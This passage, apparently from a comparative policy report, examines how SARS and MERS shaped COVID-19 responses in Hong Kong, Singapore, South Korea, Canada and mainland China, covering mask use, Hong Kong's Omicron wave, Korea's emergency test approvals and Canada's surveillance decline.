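Masks had even acquired a stigma. For *Qualitative study on the shifting sociocultural meanings of the facemask*, Siu (2016) interviewed 40 patients at a private clinic during the influenza season of January 2015. All had respiratory symptoms and had worn masks during SARS, but none was wearing one at the clinic. They remembered that in 2003 wearing a mask had shown solidarity and people without one got dirty looks. By 2015 many found masks uncomfortable or thought that wearing one made a person look seriously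 ill. Some associated masks with criminals or with the street protests of 2014. The interviews explain why these patients had stopped wearing masks, but they cannot show how common such views were, because Siu chose only people who were not wearing one.

The share of people who expected to take precautions in a future outbreak had also fallen. *Health-Promoting Behaviors, Risk Perceptions, and Attention to COVID-19-Related Information* cites research from the end of the SARS epidemic in which more than 70% of respondents said they would wear masks and avoid crowds if the disease came back. *Population Adherence to Infection Control Behaviors* reports that the share who expected to wear a mask if H5N1 avian influenza began to spread between humans fell from 73.8% in 2005 to 43.7% in 2008.

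So the daily habit faded much as the theory of atrophy predicts, but almost everyone resumed it within a few weeks in 2020. People seem to have retained the knowledge of what to do and the expectation that everyone else would do it too. One of Siu's interviewees had not known where to buy a mask before SARS, but in 2020 people his age knew where to buy one and remembered why they might need it. Google searches suggest that people in other places also remembered SARS.

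This kind of memory appears to depend on how closely a new threat resembles the old one. The influenza pandemic of 2009 soon looked mild, and few healthy people wore masks. An unexplained pneumonia from a mainland Chinese city was much closer to what people remembered. Kwok and colleagues compare the public's reaction to a "secondary immune response", the body's faster reaction when it meets the same pathogen again. The comparison works partly because immune memory is also specific, and a very different threat may not trigger it.

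We cannot be sure that SARS was the cause. Hong Kong borders the mainland, and travellers made more than 236 million land crossings of that border in 2019, so people had good reason to be afraid even without SARS. In early surveys, 96.8% of respondents in Hong Kong thought that COVID-19 would cause severe symptoms, against 19.9% in the United Kingdom, according to *Comparing Public Perceptions and Preventive Behaviors*. SARS is one likely reason for that gap, but distance from Wuhan must be another. The similarity to people's behaviour in 2003 is stronger evidence that SARS had an effect.

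### Pressure from below

Leung argues that past outbreaks had increased people's "adherence to, and even demand for" public health measures. The demand was clearest for border closure. In Cowling's February survey, 76.4% of respondents thought closing the border completely would be effective. The government had closed some crossings in late January but left others open.

In the first week of February, thousands of hospital workers went on strike to demand a full border closure. Many belonged to a new union that had grown out of the protest movement. According to the chronology compiled by Kwok and colleagues, the government closed four more crossings just after the strike began and introduced compulsory quarantine for arrivals from the mainland a few days later. The border never closed completely, but the order of events suggests that the strike had some influence. The government denied this,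 and the epidemic was also getting worse.

Distrust may have helped at this stage. Kwok and colleagues write that citizens "assumed responsibility for infection control on their own". Cowling's figures are consistent with this, since people grew more confident in their own precautions while their confidence in the government hardly changed. People didn't need to trust the government to wear masks. The protests had also given them practice in organising themselves. We therefore can't attribute the public's response entirely to SARS, since some of it came from a political crisis only a few months old.

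### Singapore and the limits of technical capacity

Hong Kong is usually compared with Singapore because both are rich, crowded cities that suffered badly from SARS. Sharma and colleagues compare them using three kinds of government capacity: analytical (gathering and interpreting evidence), operational (carrying out decisions) and political (winning trust and cooperation).

Both cities improved the first two after SARS. Singapore built electronic systems for tracing contacts and managing quarantine, and set up a committee to direct ministries in a crisis. Chua and colleagues also list a five-colour alert system, hospital drills, a network of clinics that the government could activate in an epidemic, and stockpiles of protective equipment meant to last up to six months. A specialised infectious disease centre with 330 beds opened in 2019, shortly before the COVID-19 pandemic.

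The two cities differed most in political capacity. Both governments had high public trust in 2003. By 2020 the Hong Kong government had lost it, and Sharma and colleagues conclude that this limited what its improved agencies could achieve. They cite criticism that the government was slow, reactive and not open enough.

The early results do not support this conclusion very well. Hong Kong recorded 129 COVID-19 cases per million people in the first 100 days, and Singapore recorded 260, according to Wong and colleagues. Differences in testing may account for part of that gap, but Hong Kong's government was not doing obviously worse than Singapore's, even though its citizens trusted it little. They already wanted strict precautions, so the government did not need to do much to persuade them.

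Singapore's main failure in 2020 had a different cause. From April, the virus spread through the crowded dormitories that housed several hundred thousand migrant workers. These workers accounted for more than nine in ten of the city's recorded cases that year, but few died, largely because most were young. Sharma and colleagues describe the dormitories as a blind spot in Singapore's surveillance and criticise a top-down approach and poor communication with the workers.

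SARS had given Singapore's officials little reason to look at foreign workers' housing. It had spread mainly in hospitals, and the reforms that followed strengthened hospitals, clinics and contact tracing. Citizens' trust in the government was also of limited use, because it did not give foreign workers a way to report conditions in their rooms. The government later set up separate surveillance for vulnerable groups.

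### The fifth wave

Hong Kong's early success lasted nearly two years. The figures below come from Wong and colleagues:

| Period | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| First wave, January to March 2020 | 142 | 4 |
| Second wave, March to June 2020 | 1,064 | 4 |
| Third wave, July to October 2020 | 4,118 | 103 |
| Fourth wave, November 2020 to April 2021 | 6,451 | 101 |
| No community outbreaks, May to December 2021 | 861 | 1 |
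| Fifth wave, 31 December 2021 to 31 May 2022 | 1,200,068 | 9,318 |

Hong Kong's fifth wave killed about 44 times as many people as the previous two years of the pandemic had. It began when the Omicron variant spread from a quarantine hotel, where guests had infected one another. Daily cases rose from fewer than 200 before 4 February 2022 to almost 77,000 on 3 March, according to *Contribution of low population immunity to the severe Omicron BA.2 outbreak*. At the peak, roughly 280 people were dying each day, or about 38 per million. *COVID-19 Mortality and Vaccine Coverage* (Smith, Hakim and colleagues, 2022) ranks this death rate among the highest reported anywhere since the pandemic began.

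Containment on the SARS model collapsed. During the first four waves, doctors had sent every confirmed patient to a hospital or another isolation facility. This became impossible with tens of thousands of new cases a day, even after the government had turned exhibition halls and a cruise terminal into treatment centres. By 11 March, 12,554 health workers, about one in seven, had caught the virus.

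Of the people who died, 71% were aged 80 or over, and three-quarters of that group were unvaccinated. Vaccination had been free since February 2021, and by the end of that year more than 70% of the population had received two doses. Only about 25% of people over 80 had done so, according to *Comparison of control and transmission of COVID-19 across epidemic waves*.

The fifth wave killed 6,477 unvaccinated people aged 60 or over. In this age group, two doses reduced the risk of severe disease or death by 70% with CoronaVac, the Chinese vaccine, and by 89% with the BioNTech vaccine. At those rates, giving all of them two doses would have saved roughly 4,500 to 5,800 lives, or about half to three-fifths of all deaths in the wave. The true number may be lower, because very frail people probably get less protection.

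### Did earlier success delay preparation?

Many researchers think success made Hong Kong complacent. The city had almost no virus for most of 2021, so an old person could reasonably see more risk in the vaccine than in the disease. Wong and colleagues cite surveys in which complacent people were less willing to be vaccinated, and they list other places with the same problem, including Taiwan, Macau and Western Australia.

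The government had less excuse. Containment was supposed to buy time for vaccination, but *Comparison of control and transmission of COVID-19 across epidemic waves* suggests that officials felt little urgency because they planned to continue containment whatever the vaccination rate. They began requiring proof of vaccination at restaurants, shops and many other places on 24 February 2022, when the wave was already out of control.

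SARS may have encouraged this way of thinking, because containment alone had ended it and officials had never needed to plan for a virus that would eventually reach everyone. But Singapore is strong evidence that experience of SARS did not make the mistake inevitable, because its government treated containment as temporary until vulnerable people had been vaccinated. During the Omicron waves of early 2022, deaths from all causes peaked at 34% above normal in Singapore, 44% in Taiwan, 71% in South Korea and 169% in Hong Kong, according to *Changes in all-cause and cause-specific excess mortality*.

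Low trust is another possible explanation, since people who distrust institutions are generally less willing to accept a vaccine. In April 2020, long before success against the virus could have made people complacent, only 45.3% of 1,501 adults in a Hong Kong survey intended to be vaccinated against COVID-19. But distrust cannot easily explain why vaccination was lowest among the oldest people, because the 2019 protests had drawn their strongest support from the young, and young adults were much more likely to be vaccinated than people over 80. Fear of side effects probably mattered more among the old.

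The city's living conditions and the virus itself also made the wave worse. More than a fifth of Hong Kong's population is 65 or over, and a larger share of its old people live in care homes than in most other countries, so the virus could reach many frail people at once. It also seems to have spread between flats in tall buildings through shared drains and air shafts. The BA.2 form of Omicron spread quickly, and *Epidemiology of Infections with SARS-CoV-2 Omicron BA.2 Variant, Hong Kong, January–March 2022* reports evidence that it may not have been much milder than the original virus in people without vaccine protection. The government was also under political pressure to continue containment because it wanted to reopen the border with mainland China, which was still trying to eliminate the virus.

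These factors explain why a large wave was hard to avoid, but not why so many old people were still unvaccinated when it came, ten months after free vaccines became available. Earlier success made it tempting to delay vaccination, and the delay was deadly because the government had failed to plan for the end of containment. Containment still saved many lives. By late September 2022, Hong Kong had lost roughly 1,400 people per million to COVID-19, about three times Taiwan's rate but less than half that of the United States or the United Kingdom.

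## South Korea: MERS in 2015 and the reforms that followed

MERS exposed several specific failures in South Korea in 2015, less than five years before COVID-19 arrived, and the government changed the law to address most of them. One change created an emergency procedure for approving diagnostic tests, which was in use 15 days after the first COVID-19 case. The procedure is probably the clearest example in East Asia of a law that preserved the lesson of an earlier epidemic.

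### One traveller and 186 cases

In May 2015 a 68-year-old man fell ill after returning to South Korea from the Middle East. Doctors did not routinely ask patients about recent travel, and he was not diagnosed with MERS until 20 May, nine days after his first symptoms. Yang, Noh and colleagues trace the early spread mainly to one of the hospitals that had admitted him (*How lessons learned from the 2015 Middle East respiratory syndrome outbreak affected*, 2021). The outbreak reached 186 cases, the last on 4 July, and 38 people died.

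A MERS patient infects fewer than one other person on average, so an imported case usually causes only a small cluster. In South Korea, conditions in hospitals let the virus spread further. Patients could consult any doctor and often went from one hospital to another. Emergency rooms were crowded, several patients shared a room, and relatives did much of the nursing. Yang and colleagues attribute about 80% of transmission to five superspreading events. Of the 186 patients, 173 caught MERS in a hospital, clinic or ambulance, and 71 were relatives, carers or visitors.

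Health officials made the outbreak worse by defining close contacts too narrowly. They counted only people who had touched a patient or spent at least an hour within two metres of one, so they missed many others who had caught the virus. The government also withheld the names of affected hospitals until June, so people could not tell which ones to avoid, and rumours spread on social media.

Testing was also slow to expand. The national laboratory did every test until 30 May, and hospital laboratories joined only in the first week of June. South Korea had no approved MERS test, so hospitals used kits sold for research, and officials had to work out which were reliable.

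South Korea already had an agency for such emergencies, the Korea Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (KCDC), which the government had founded in 2004 in response to SARS, according to Kwon, Lee and colleagues (2020) in *Republic of Korea's COVID-19 Preparedness and Response*. But KCDC had limited authority. Park (2017), in *Infectious disease-related laws*, describes how command passed from KCDC to the health ministry, then to the public safety ministry and finally to the president's office, while officials created three more task forces in early June. The authorities also took many measures without the legal power to do so. South Korea had largely escaped SARS, and creating a new agency afterward had done little to prepare it for MERS.

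### What changed before 2020

*COVID-19 legislative response and challenges in Republic of Korea* (Shin and Ki, 2026) separates the laws that followed MERS from those passed during COVID-19. The table below combines this review with the accounts by Yang, Kwon and their colleagues.

| Failure in 2015 | Reform before COVID-19 | Use in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals had no approved test | Emergency use authorization for unlicensed tests | The first kit won approval on 4 February |
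| The government hid hospital names | A duty to publish patients' routes, transport and the hospitals they visited | Authorities posted routes on websites and apps |
| Tracers had a weak legal basis for using personal data | Power to demand location and other personal records | Investigators checked interviews against phone, card and camera records |
| Command passed from one body to another | A stronger KCDC, with a 24-hour operations centre from January 2016 | KCDC formed a task force on 3 January |
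| Trained investigators were scarce | An increase in central investigators from 34 to 77 | Teams traced contacts, with help from private doctors |
| Emergency rooms were crowded | Compulsory isolation rooms at regional emergency centres, and higher fees for minor complaints | Hospitals screened patients separately, but Daegu ran out of beds |
| The law had no clear rules on compensation | Paid leave and living support in quarantine | 324,160 people had gone into quarantine by 10 June |

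Some of these links are stronger than others. The approval of tests is clearly dated and documented. The operations centre's effect is much harder to judge, because Taiwan and Hong Kong were also watching Wuhan closely by early January. Paid leave probably made quarantine easier to obey, and officials recorded only 531 violations among those 324,160 people. But anyone who broke quarantine risked a fine of up to 10 million won (about $8,300) or a year in prison, and many had a tracking app on their phones. Neighbours reported 162 of the violations and the app detected 141.

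Funding increased after the new laws passed. Kwon and colleagues report that annual spending on new infectious diseases rose by 182% between 2015 and 2020, to 194 billion won, while total government spending rose by 36%. Lee (2020) reports in *Steering the Private Sector in COVID-19 Diagnostic Test Kit Development* that the budget had already grown by 134% in 2016. Nearly three-quarters of the five-year increase therefore came in the first year after MERS, as the idea of a policy window predicts. Spending did not fall afterwards, so the theory of atrophy fits South Korea poorly.

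The new system had a small test in September 2018, when a traveller arrived from the Middle East with MERS and went to a hospital the same day. Staff recognised the disease at once, and investigators found 21 close contacts and 487 casual ones. Nobody else caught it. One success is weak evidence that the system worked, because MERS usually spreads poorly. Still, the fast response was encouraging after the nine-day delay in 2015, and it gave officials some recent practice.

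### What the legislature added during COVID-19

South Korea adopted other measures associated with its response only after the pandemic began. In March 2020 the legislature introduced fines for suspected patients who refused a test, allowed bans on exporting critical medical supplies, and raised the minimum number of central investigators from 30 to 100. Local governments gained the power to request location data themselves. KCDC became an independent agency under a new name in September 2020. Compensation for small businesses and the legal basis for remote consultations also date from the pandemic.

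Shin and Ki's classification is useful but imperfect. Their two periods overlap in 2020, and their post-MERS measures include vaccine passes, which can only have come with COVID-19 vaccines. They list fast-track approval of medical products only under COVID-19, although the fast-track procedure for tests was several years older. The three experts who sorted the laws had also helped make policy during both epidemics, so they were partly judging their own work.

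Even the older powers were slow to use at first, because MERS had led the government to settle who could see patients' data but not to build a quick way to obtain them. Investigators had to send a separate request to the police, a phone company or a card company for each case, and assembling a patient's movements took about a day. A new data platform later cut this to ten minutes. Investigators were also scarce, and a team of three needed two or three days to review one patient.

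### The exercise of 17 December 2019

In 2018 KCDC formed a small team to prepare its laboratories for outbreaks of unknown diseases. Criticism over MERS was one motive, according to RNZ's *South Korean emergency exercise led to faster Covid-19 response* (2020). Earlier in 2018, WHO had added "disease X", an unknown future pathogen, to its list of research priorities.

On 17 December 2019, two weeks before China announced the outbreak in Wuhan, 22 officials and specialists met for a tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through an imaginary crisis. *2019 Tabletop Exercise for Laboratory Diagnosis and Analyses of Unknown Disease Outbreaks* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2020) describes the scenario. A Korean family of four comes home from a tour of mainland China and Hong Kong. Three of them are coughing or soon will be, but nobody has a fever yet, so the airport's thermal cameras miss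 them. The father goes to work, attends a meeting and has dinner with friends. He and the grandfather die within days, and colleagues, friends and a nurse fall ill.

The participants first discussed how to trace contacts through interviews, medical records, security cameras, card payments and phone locations. They then worked through the laboratory steps of ruling out known diseases, growing the virus in cells and reading its genetic sequence. In the scenario, identifying a new coronavirus took 12 days from the arrival of the first samples. The team concluded from the exercise that it needed a pan-coronavirus test, which can detect any coronavirus, including a previously unknown one.

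*Early Laboratory Preparedness of the Korea Disease Control and Prevention Agency*, by Kim, Kang and colleagues, describes how the pan-coronavirus test was used in practice. The test copies two short stretches of a gene found in coronaviruses, and the laboratory then sequences them to identify the virus. On 3 January the team decided to test suspected patients for 31 known pathogens and to run the pan-coronavirus test as well. The first suspected patient, on 7 January, tested negative for everything. On 19 January a woman from Wuhan arrived at Incheon airport with a fever. Her sample was negative for eight common respiratory viruses but positive on the pan-coronavirus test, and the sequence matched the genome that China had released a week earlier. She became South Korea's first confirmed case the next day.

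Lee Sang-won, the KCDC expert who led the drill, called it "blind luck" that the scenario came true. The team had chosen a coronavirus from China because of SARS and MERS, so only the timing was luck. Lee also said that the exercise had saved much time, which is plausible for the first few weeks. The pan-coronavirus test took one to two days, according to the trade publication Dailypharm, and by 31 January public laboratories were switching to a faster test that KCDC had adapted from a method on WHO's website. The mass testing of February and March relied on this newer kind of test. Taiwan's laboratory had a four-hour test by 12 January, so a good laboratory could develop a fast test without this particular exercise. In South Korea, the exercise mainly helped officials find the first patients.

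### From a railway station to 20,000 tests a day

On 27 January, when South Korea had four known cases, health officials called representatives of more than 20 companies away from their Lunar New Year holiday to a meeting at Seoul's main railway station. The officials said the country needed a test immediately and promised quick approval, according to a Reuters investigation in The Japan Times (2020). KCDC published its own test method two days later so that manufacturers could build on it.

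Under the emergency procedure, a company submitted its documents and performance data. KCDC and the Korean Society for Laboratory Medicine, a professional association, then checked whether the kit performed at least as well as KCDC's own test. If it did, KCDC asked the Ministry of Food and Drug Safety to authorise it. The ministry approved the first kit, from Kogene Biotech, on 4 February, eight days after the meeting. Ordinary approval takes about a year, according to Medical Xpress (2020).

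About 50 hospitals began using the kit on 7 February. The day before, the Asia Business Daily's *Changes in Medical Guidelines to Allow Testing Without Traveling to China* reported that this would raise testing to 2,000 cases but still leave demand unmet. A second company, Seegene, won approval on 12 February. By 9 March, 118 laboratories could run about 20,000 tests a day.

The procedure traded some accuracy for speed. Lee Hyuk-min, who headed the laboratory society's coronavirus task force, admitted that a kit approved in a week "isn't as good as" one that had gone through a year of trials. The government reduced the risk of errors by cross-checking early results against its own, and each new laboratory had to pass a proficiency test before it could take patients' samples.

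### How much of the speed came from the law?

In 2015, hospital laboratories began MERS testing 14 to 17 days after the first confirmed case. In 2020, they began COVID-19 testing after 18 days, so on this measure the reforms saved no time.

The measure is misleading, though, because the task in 2020 was harder. By 2015, scientists had known the MERS virus since 2012 and research kits for it were already on sale. For COVID-19, companies had to develop kits from a genome published in mid-January. The outbreaks were also at different stages. MERS was near its peak by the first week of June 2015, whereas South Korea had fewer than 30 known COVID-19 cases when hospitals started testing on 7 February. In 2020, officials had acted before the outbreak forced them to, and the hospitals' kits had been properly evaluated.

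Without the emergency procedure, the government would probably have allowed research kits again, as in 2015, and argued about their quality for a week or more, rather than wait a year for ordinary approval. Even a short delay could have done serious harm. On 18 February a case came to light in the southeastern city of Daegu, and it led investigators to a huge cluster in the Shincheonji Church. The church's Daegu branch had about 10,000 members. At 2,000 tests a day, testing them all would have used the entire country's capacity for five days.

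South Korea's speed in 2020 came from practice with the law as well as from the law itself. The country first used emergency authorization in 2016, for the Zika virus, and took about 60 days to approve kits, recruit hospital laboratories and start testing. In 2020 the same steps took about ten days. The two tests relied on the same basic technique, and KCDC and the laboratory society could reuse the procedures they had worked out for Zika. Taiwan's command centre benefited in a similar way from its activations between SARS and COVID-19.

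The officials' own memories must also have mattered. "It is engraved in our mind," Lee Sang-won said of MERS. People who had been through the 2015 outbreak were still in their posts and needed no persuading that four cases could become an epidemic. As in Taiwan, we can't separate the influence of these memories from that of the law. A similar emergency law in the United States made it harder for hospital laboratories to introduce their own tests, so the effect of such a law depends heavily on how it is written and who applies it.

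South Korea also had companies that could make the kits. Sora Lee attributes this capacity partly to MERS, and reports that $67 million of the $135 million infectious disease budget in 2016 went to research and development. The money probably helped, but the industry was already growing and looking to foreign markets. Seegene's chief executive told Korea Biomedical Review that the company started work on a test in mid-January, before the government called its meeting. A country with the same law but no manufacturers would have had to wait for imports.

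The Daegu outbreak made mass testing more urgent and easier to direct. Institut Montaigne, a French think tank, argues that the cluster pushed the government into its mass-testing policy. By June the cluster accounted for 43% of South Korea's cases. Officials knew which group to test and had the church's membership list, which would have been of little use if the same number of infections had been scattered among strangers across the country. About 40% of the church members in Daegu turned out to be infected. Many of them were young, which partly explains why South Korea had recorded only 277 deaths among 12,003 cases by 12 June.

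But the system also worked after Daegu. South Korea kept new cases below 100 a day from mid-March to mid-August without a general lockdown, according to Brookings (2021), and more testing and contact tracing quickly reduced a second wave in August. A third wave followed in December, when people tired of taking precautions relaxed them over the winter holidays. The reforms had made it quicker to find infected people, but the government still depended on the public to keep taking precautions.

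### The privacy dispute

The duty to publish patients' routes was a direct reaction to the secrecy of 2015. It led some local governments to the opposite extreme, publishing patients' sex and age along with the restaurants and shops they had visited. Kwon and colleagues note that such detail could expose people's private lives and seemed to hurt the businesses named.

The National Human Rights Commission advised the authorities not to reveal excessive detail, and the government issued guidelines. In March 2020 the legislature let patients appeal against inaccurate information. Later changes required officials to remove information once it had served its purpose and to report each year on how they handled personal data. Publishing too much could make cases harder to find as well as harm privacy, because people who feared being identified might avoid testing, so the government also introduced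 anonymous tests.

Most South Koreans seem to have accepted the policy. In a survey that Kwon and colleagues cite, 68% supported the level of disclosure at the time. But majority support does little to reassure the minority whose movements appear online. The paper, which drew on guidance from the health ministry, somewhat understates the risk to privacy by describing it as minimal.

The dispute also confused the power to collect a patient's records with the power to publish the patient's movements. Investigators could use phone and card records to find contacts without telling the public where the patient had eaten. Publication helps only when investigators cannot identify the contacts, and then publishing the place and time would usually be enough. Officials had learned from MERS that hiding information was dangerous, but the outbreak had given them little experience of the harm that publishing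 it could do.

### Hospital reforms and a community epidemic

Shin and Ki observe that the post-MERS reforms concentrated on spread inside hospitals. This was reasonable after an outbreak in which 93% of patients caught the disease in a healthcare setting. The reforms were still useful in 2020, when hospitals set up separate screening stations, restricted visitors and kept ordinary services running. But COVID-19 also spread through churches, call centres, nightclubs, fitness classes and nursing homes, where better emergency rooms could do little to stop it.

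The outbreak in Daegu exposed the limits of the hospital reforms within days. South Korea had 12.4 hospital beds per 1,000 people, the second-highest rate in the OECD, but it initially sent every confirmed patient to hospital, however mild the illness. Beds in the city ran out, and some patients died at home waiting for one. Fewer than 10% of the country's hospitals were public, and private hospitals had been reluctant to pay for isolation rooms that would stand empty most of the time. The post-MERS laws had provided for specialised infectious disease hospitals, but Shin and Ki list the regional ones among the measures of the COVID-19 period.

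The government adapted quickly. It began sorting patients by severity, moved some to other provinces and turned dormitories and training centres into "living treatment centres" for mild cases. The centres had treated 4,016 people by 19 June. None of these measures came from the experience of MERS, which had made most of its known patients seriously ill and had never produced thousands of mild cases at once.

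The Omicron wave of early 2022 was even less like the outbreaks that MERS had prepared South Korea for. The country had vaccinated widely before the wave arrived, and Shin and Ki note that the disease had become much less severe. But so many people caught it that deaths still rose further above normal than in Singapore or Taiwan. The government could no longer send every patient to a hospital or treatment centre, and it had to create a legal framework for home isolation.

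## Canada and mainland China: places hit by SARS that were slow in 2020

Canada and mainland China both suffered badly from SARS and built new defences afterwards, yet both lost weeks at the start of COVID-19. Canada's government heard about the Wuhan outbreak almost immediately but rated the risk as low until mid-March. China had a reporting system designed for this kind of outbreak, but officials did not tell the public that the virus was spreading between people until 20 January.

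### Toronto in 2003

On 7 March 2003, one patient with SARS went to Vancouver General Hospital and another to Scarborough Grace Hospital in Toronto. The disease barely spread in Vancouver, but Toronto had the largest outbreak outside Asia. The SARS Commission's *Thirteen Essential Questions*, part of the final report of Ontario's public inquiry, reports 375 probable and suspected cases and 44 deaths. Of those patients, 270 caught the disease in health care settings, and 169 were health workers.

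In mid-May the Ontario government relaxed hospital precautions and ended its state of emergency, because doctors had found no new cases for two incubation periods. SARS was still spreading unnoticed at North York General Hospital, and a second outbreak followed. The Commission blamed poor surveillance more than the government's decision.

Ontario entered 2003 with no pandemic plan and no quick way to alert doctors. Hospital staff in Vancouver had received a warning about a strange new disease in China and Hong Kong, but those in Toronto had not. Vancouver General also began with the strictest precautions for any undiagnosed respiratory illness and relaxed them as doctors learned more. The SARS Commission acknowledged that Vancouver had also been lucky, but the comparison with Toronto supported the main advice in its *Recommendations*, that "action to reduce risk need not await scientific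 certainty". By 2007 Ontario had written this precautionary principle into its public health law, according to *SARS and Health Worker Safety* (2007).

Before SARS, Ontario had neglected the lessons of earlier crises. Inquiries into contaminated blood and drinking water had identified many of the faults that SARS later exposed. The SARS Commission's *Spring of Fear* blames governments of all three political parties for severely underfunding public health. The Commission therefore had good reason to fear that governments would neglect the lessons of SARS too.

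### Canada's new agency and its decline

The federal government founded the Public Health Agency of Canada in 2004 and put a Chief Public Health Officer in charge. Governments also stockpiled protective equipment. The new agency took over the Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN), a unit that had scanned the world's news for signs of outbreaks since the late 1990s. Its improved system, launched in 2004, could process several languages, including Chinese and Arabic. GPHIN later won credit for detecting the 2009 influenza pandemic and MERS early.

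Witek and Schwartz describe how these defences weakened. When the agency was about ten years old, a budget bill made its head, the Chief Public Health Officer, a scientific adviser who no longer controlled its staff, budget or agenda. Administrators who knew little about outbreaks replaced experts. Late in 2018, when there was no sign of a pandemic, managers told GPHIN to concentrate on domestic matters. By 2019 more than half of the agency's budget went to health promotion and disease prevention, some of which may have duplicated other organisations' work.

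The stockpile shrank too. Annual spending on warehouse leases fell from 7.7 million Canadian dollars in 2010–11 to 2.5 million in 2019. When the agency closed a warehouse that year, it threw away two million expired N95 masks, which fit tightly and filter out fine particles. Witek and Schwartz also cite a press report that roughly 55 million masks had expired in Ontario. N95 masks last about five years, so a government that buys them after an epidemic and never replaces them will have few reliable ones a decade later.

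The agency knew about these problems because its own auditors had reported them in 2010 and 2013. Officials had promised a proper assessment of needs, but they kept buying whatever the budget allowed and did not track the age of some stock, according to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Accounts' *Securing Personal Protective Equipment and Medical Devices* (2022). The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Securing Personal Protective Equipment and Medical Devices* reports that the federal government had spent more than $7 billion on protective equipment and medical devices by the end of 2020. Better stockpiles would have avoided only part of that spending, but the $5 million a year saved on warehouses was very small by comparison.

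GPHIN declined in ways that its budget mostly did not show. The *Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN) Independent Review Panel Final Report* (2021) estimates that the unit's staff fell from 15.1 full-time posts in 2009–10 to 10.9 in 2019–20, while its spending rose from $2.3 million to $2.8 million, not adjusted for inflation. The agency's senior surveillance post had been vacant since 2017, and some managers directly above GPHIN could not explain what its alerts were for.

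The theory of atrophy fits Canada reasonably well. The 2009 influenza pandemic revived vigilance, with new national plans and 887 GPHIN alerts in a single year, but much of that vigilance was gone ten years later. However, Witek and Schwartz chose countries whose performance was already known and relied largely on official documents and press reports, so their study illustrates the theory more than it tests it. They also attribute much of the damage to Stephen Harper's government, which wanted a smaller state, and add that Justin Trudeau's did little to repair it.

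Canada had never fixed some other weaknesses, so atrophy cannot explain them. A national committee on SARS found that poor information technology had slowed the response in 2003, and in 1999, 2002 and 2008 federal auditors called for better sharing of disease data. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Pandemic Preparedness, Surveillance, and Border Control Measures* (2021) reports that from February to June 2020, only 4% of COVID-19 cases reached the federal agency within the agreed 24 hours. The agency's staff copied and pasted data files by hand, and only 10% of the case forms gave information on symptoms, their starting date and risk factors.

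### A timely warning and a low risk rating

Witek and Schwartz describe the changes at GPHIN as "dismantling the pandemic radar". Yet GPHIN noticed the Wuhan outbreak at 10:30 p.m. Ottawa time on 30 December 2019, according to the GPHIN Review Panel's *Interim report for the review of the Global Public Health Intelligence Network* (2021). The agency's leaders had a special report on it by the morning of 1 January and told provincial health officers the next day. The panel found no evidence that GPHIN could have detected the outbreak earlier.

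GPHIN did not issue a formal alert, which would also have gone to about 520 subscribers abroad. It had sent between 21 and 61 alerts a year from 2015 to 2018, but only one in 2019, after the agency began to require approval from senior managers. Officials defended this by saying that other services had already spread the news. The lack of an alert may have mattered to foreign governments, but it cannot explain Canada's slow response, because Canadian officials already had the information.

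Agency staff then underestimated the disease. On 15 January the agency activated its national response plan, and its guidance called for an assessment of whether the disease could become a pandemic and how it would affect Canada. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada found that staff never did this assessment. They used a rapid method, still being tested, that covered only the risk at the time. With few or no cases in the country, this method was bound to produce a low rating, and it did so in four assessments in a row. The agency raised the rating to high on 16 March, when Canada had 401 confirmed cases.

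This was nearly the opposite of what the SARS Commission had advised. But the precautionary principle had become part of Ontario law, while the federal government controlled the border and the national risk rating. The federal Quarantine Act instead required officials to consider every reasonable alternative before restricting entry. National pandemic guidance also expressed doubt that border restrictions were useful.

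WHO advised against travel restrictions on 30 January, the day it declared an international emergency, so Canadian officials could say that they had followed international advice. Taiwan had acted without waiting for it. An independent panel later concluded that the outbreak had probably met the criteria for an emergency declaration by 22 January, according to Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic*.

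Canada made quarantine compulsory for travellers on 25 March, two months after Taiwan had begun confining arrivals from Hubei to their homes. About 1.7 million people had entered Canada in the previous 12 days, when quarantine was still voluntary. The federal public health agency, which had to run the compulsory quarantine, had never planned for one on a national scale. For two-thirds of the travellers under quarantine orders in May and June, it did not know whether they were complying. It also lacked the experience of Toronto's health department, which had quarantined thousands of people during SARS.

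Canada also lacked recent practice. COVID-19 arrived before a large pandemic exercise it had scheduled with the provinces for 2020. The national plan did help in one respect, by settling in advance how federal and provincial officials would work together, and their joint committee was meeting by late January. The auditors also credit the agency with adapting quickly once it recognised the danger.

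### Did some provinces remember better?

Canadian provinces run their own health systems, so they could have acted on the lessons of SARS without the federal government. British Columbia seems to have done so. Its chief health official, Bonnie Henry, had helped lead Toronto's response to SARS. In late March 2020 she began restricting care home staff to a single workplace, about four weeks before a similar order took effect in Ontario. By the end of the year, COVID-19 had killed roughly 175 people per million in British Columbia, 300 in Ontario and 950 in Quebec.

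Canadian provinces with more experience of SARS did not consistently do better against COVID-19. Ontario had almost all of Canada's SARS deaths, yet it did worse than British Columbia. The four Atlantic provinces had hardly any experience of SARS and lost only about 30 people per million, helped by their small populations and strict limits on travel from the rest of Canada. Quebec was unlucky in its timing, because families returned from spring holidays abroad in early March, before officials advised against travel. Many care homes in Quebec and Ontario were also badly short of staff.

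Henry's experience may well have helped, but one official in one province is too little evidence to separate its effect from those of these other differences. British Columbia was also better prepared than Ontario before SARS, so its advantage in 2020 may have come from older strengths.

### China's direct reporting system

In 2003 the Chinese government concealed the SARS outbreak. It told WHO only in February, about three months after the first patients fell ill. In April a military doctor, Jiang Yanyong, revealed that Beijing's hospitals had far more cases than officials admitted, and the government dismissed the health minister and the mayor of Beijing. Disease reports at the time passed up through each level of government, where officials could delay or alter them.

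In 2004 China introduced an online system that let hospitals enter cases directly into a national database. Chinese officials claimed that it cut the average time for a report from five days to four hours. Because a new disease has no name to enter, the health ministry also created a category for pneumonia of unknown cause. It covered patients with fever and signs of pneumonia on a scan whose blood tests fitted a viral infection and who had not improved on antibiotics. An alert was meant to travel in four steps:

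1. A doctor who cannot explain such a case reports it within the hospital, and senior colleagues review it.
2. If they cannot explain it either, the hospital enters the case online and tells the local disease control centre.
3. Local investigators interview the patient, take samples and look for related cases.
4. National officials, who can see the entry without waiting for a local report, decide whether to send their own team.

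China also passed a general law on emergencies in 2007, and the central government set up an office to coordinate ministries and local governments in a disaster, according to SMU City Perspectives' *Before COVID-19, there was SARS*. Universities and the academy that trains senior officials began to teach emergency management.

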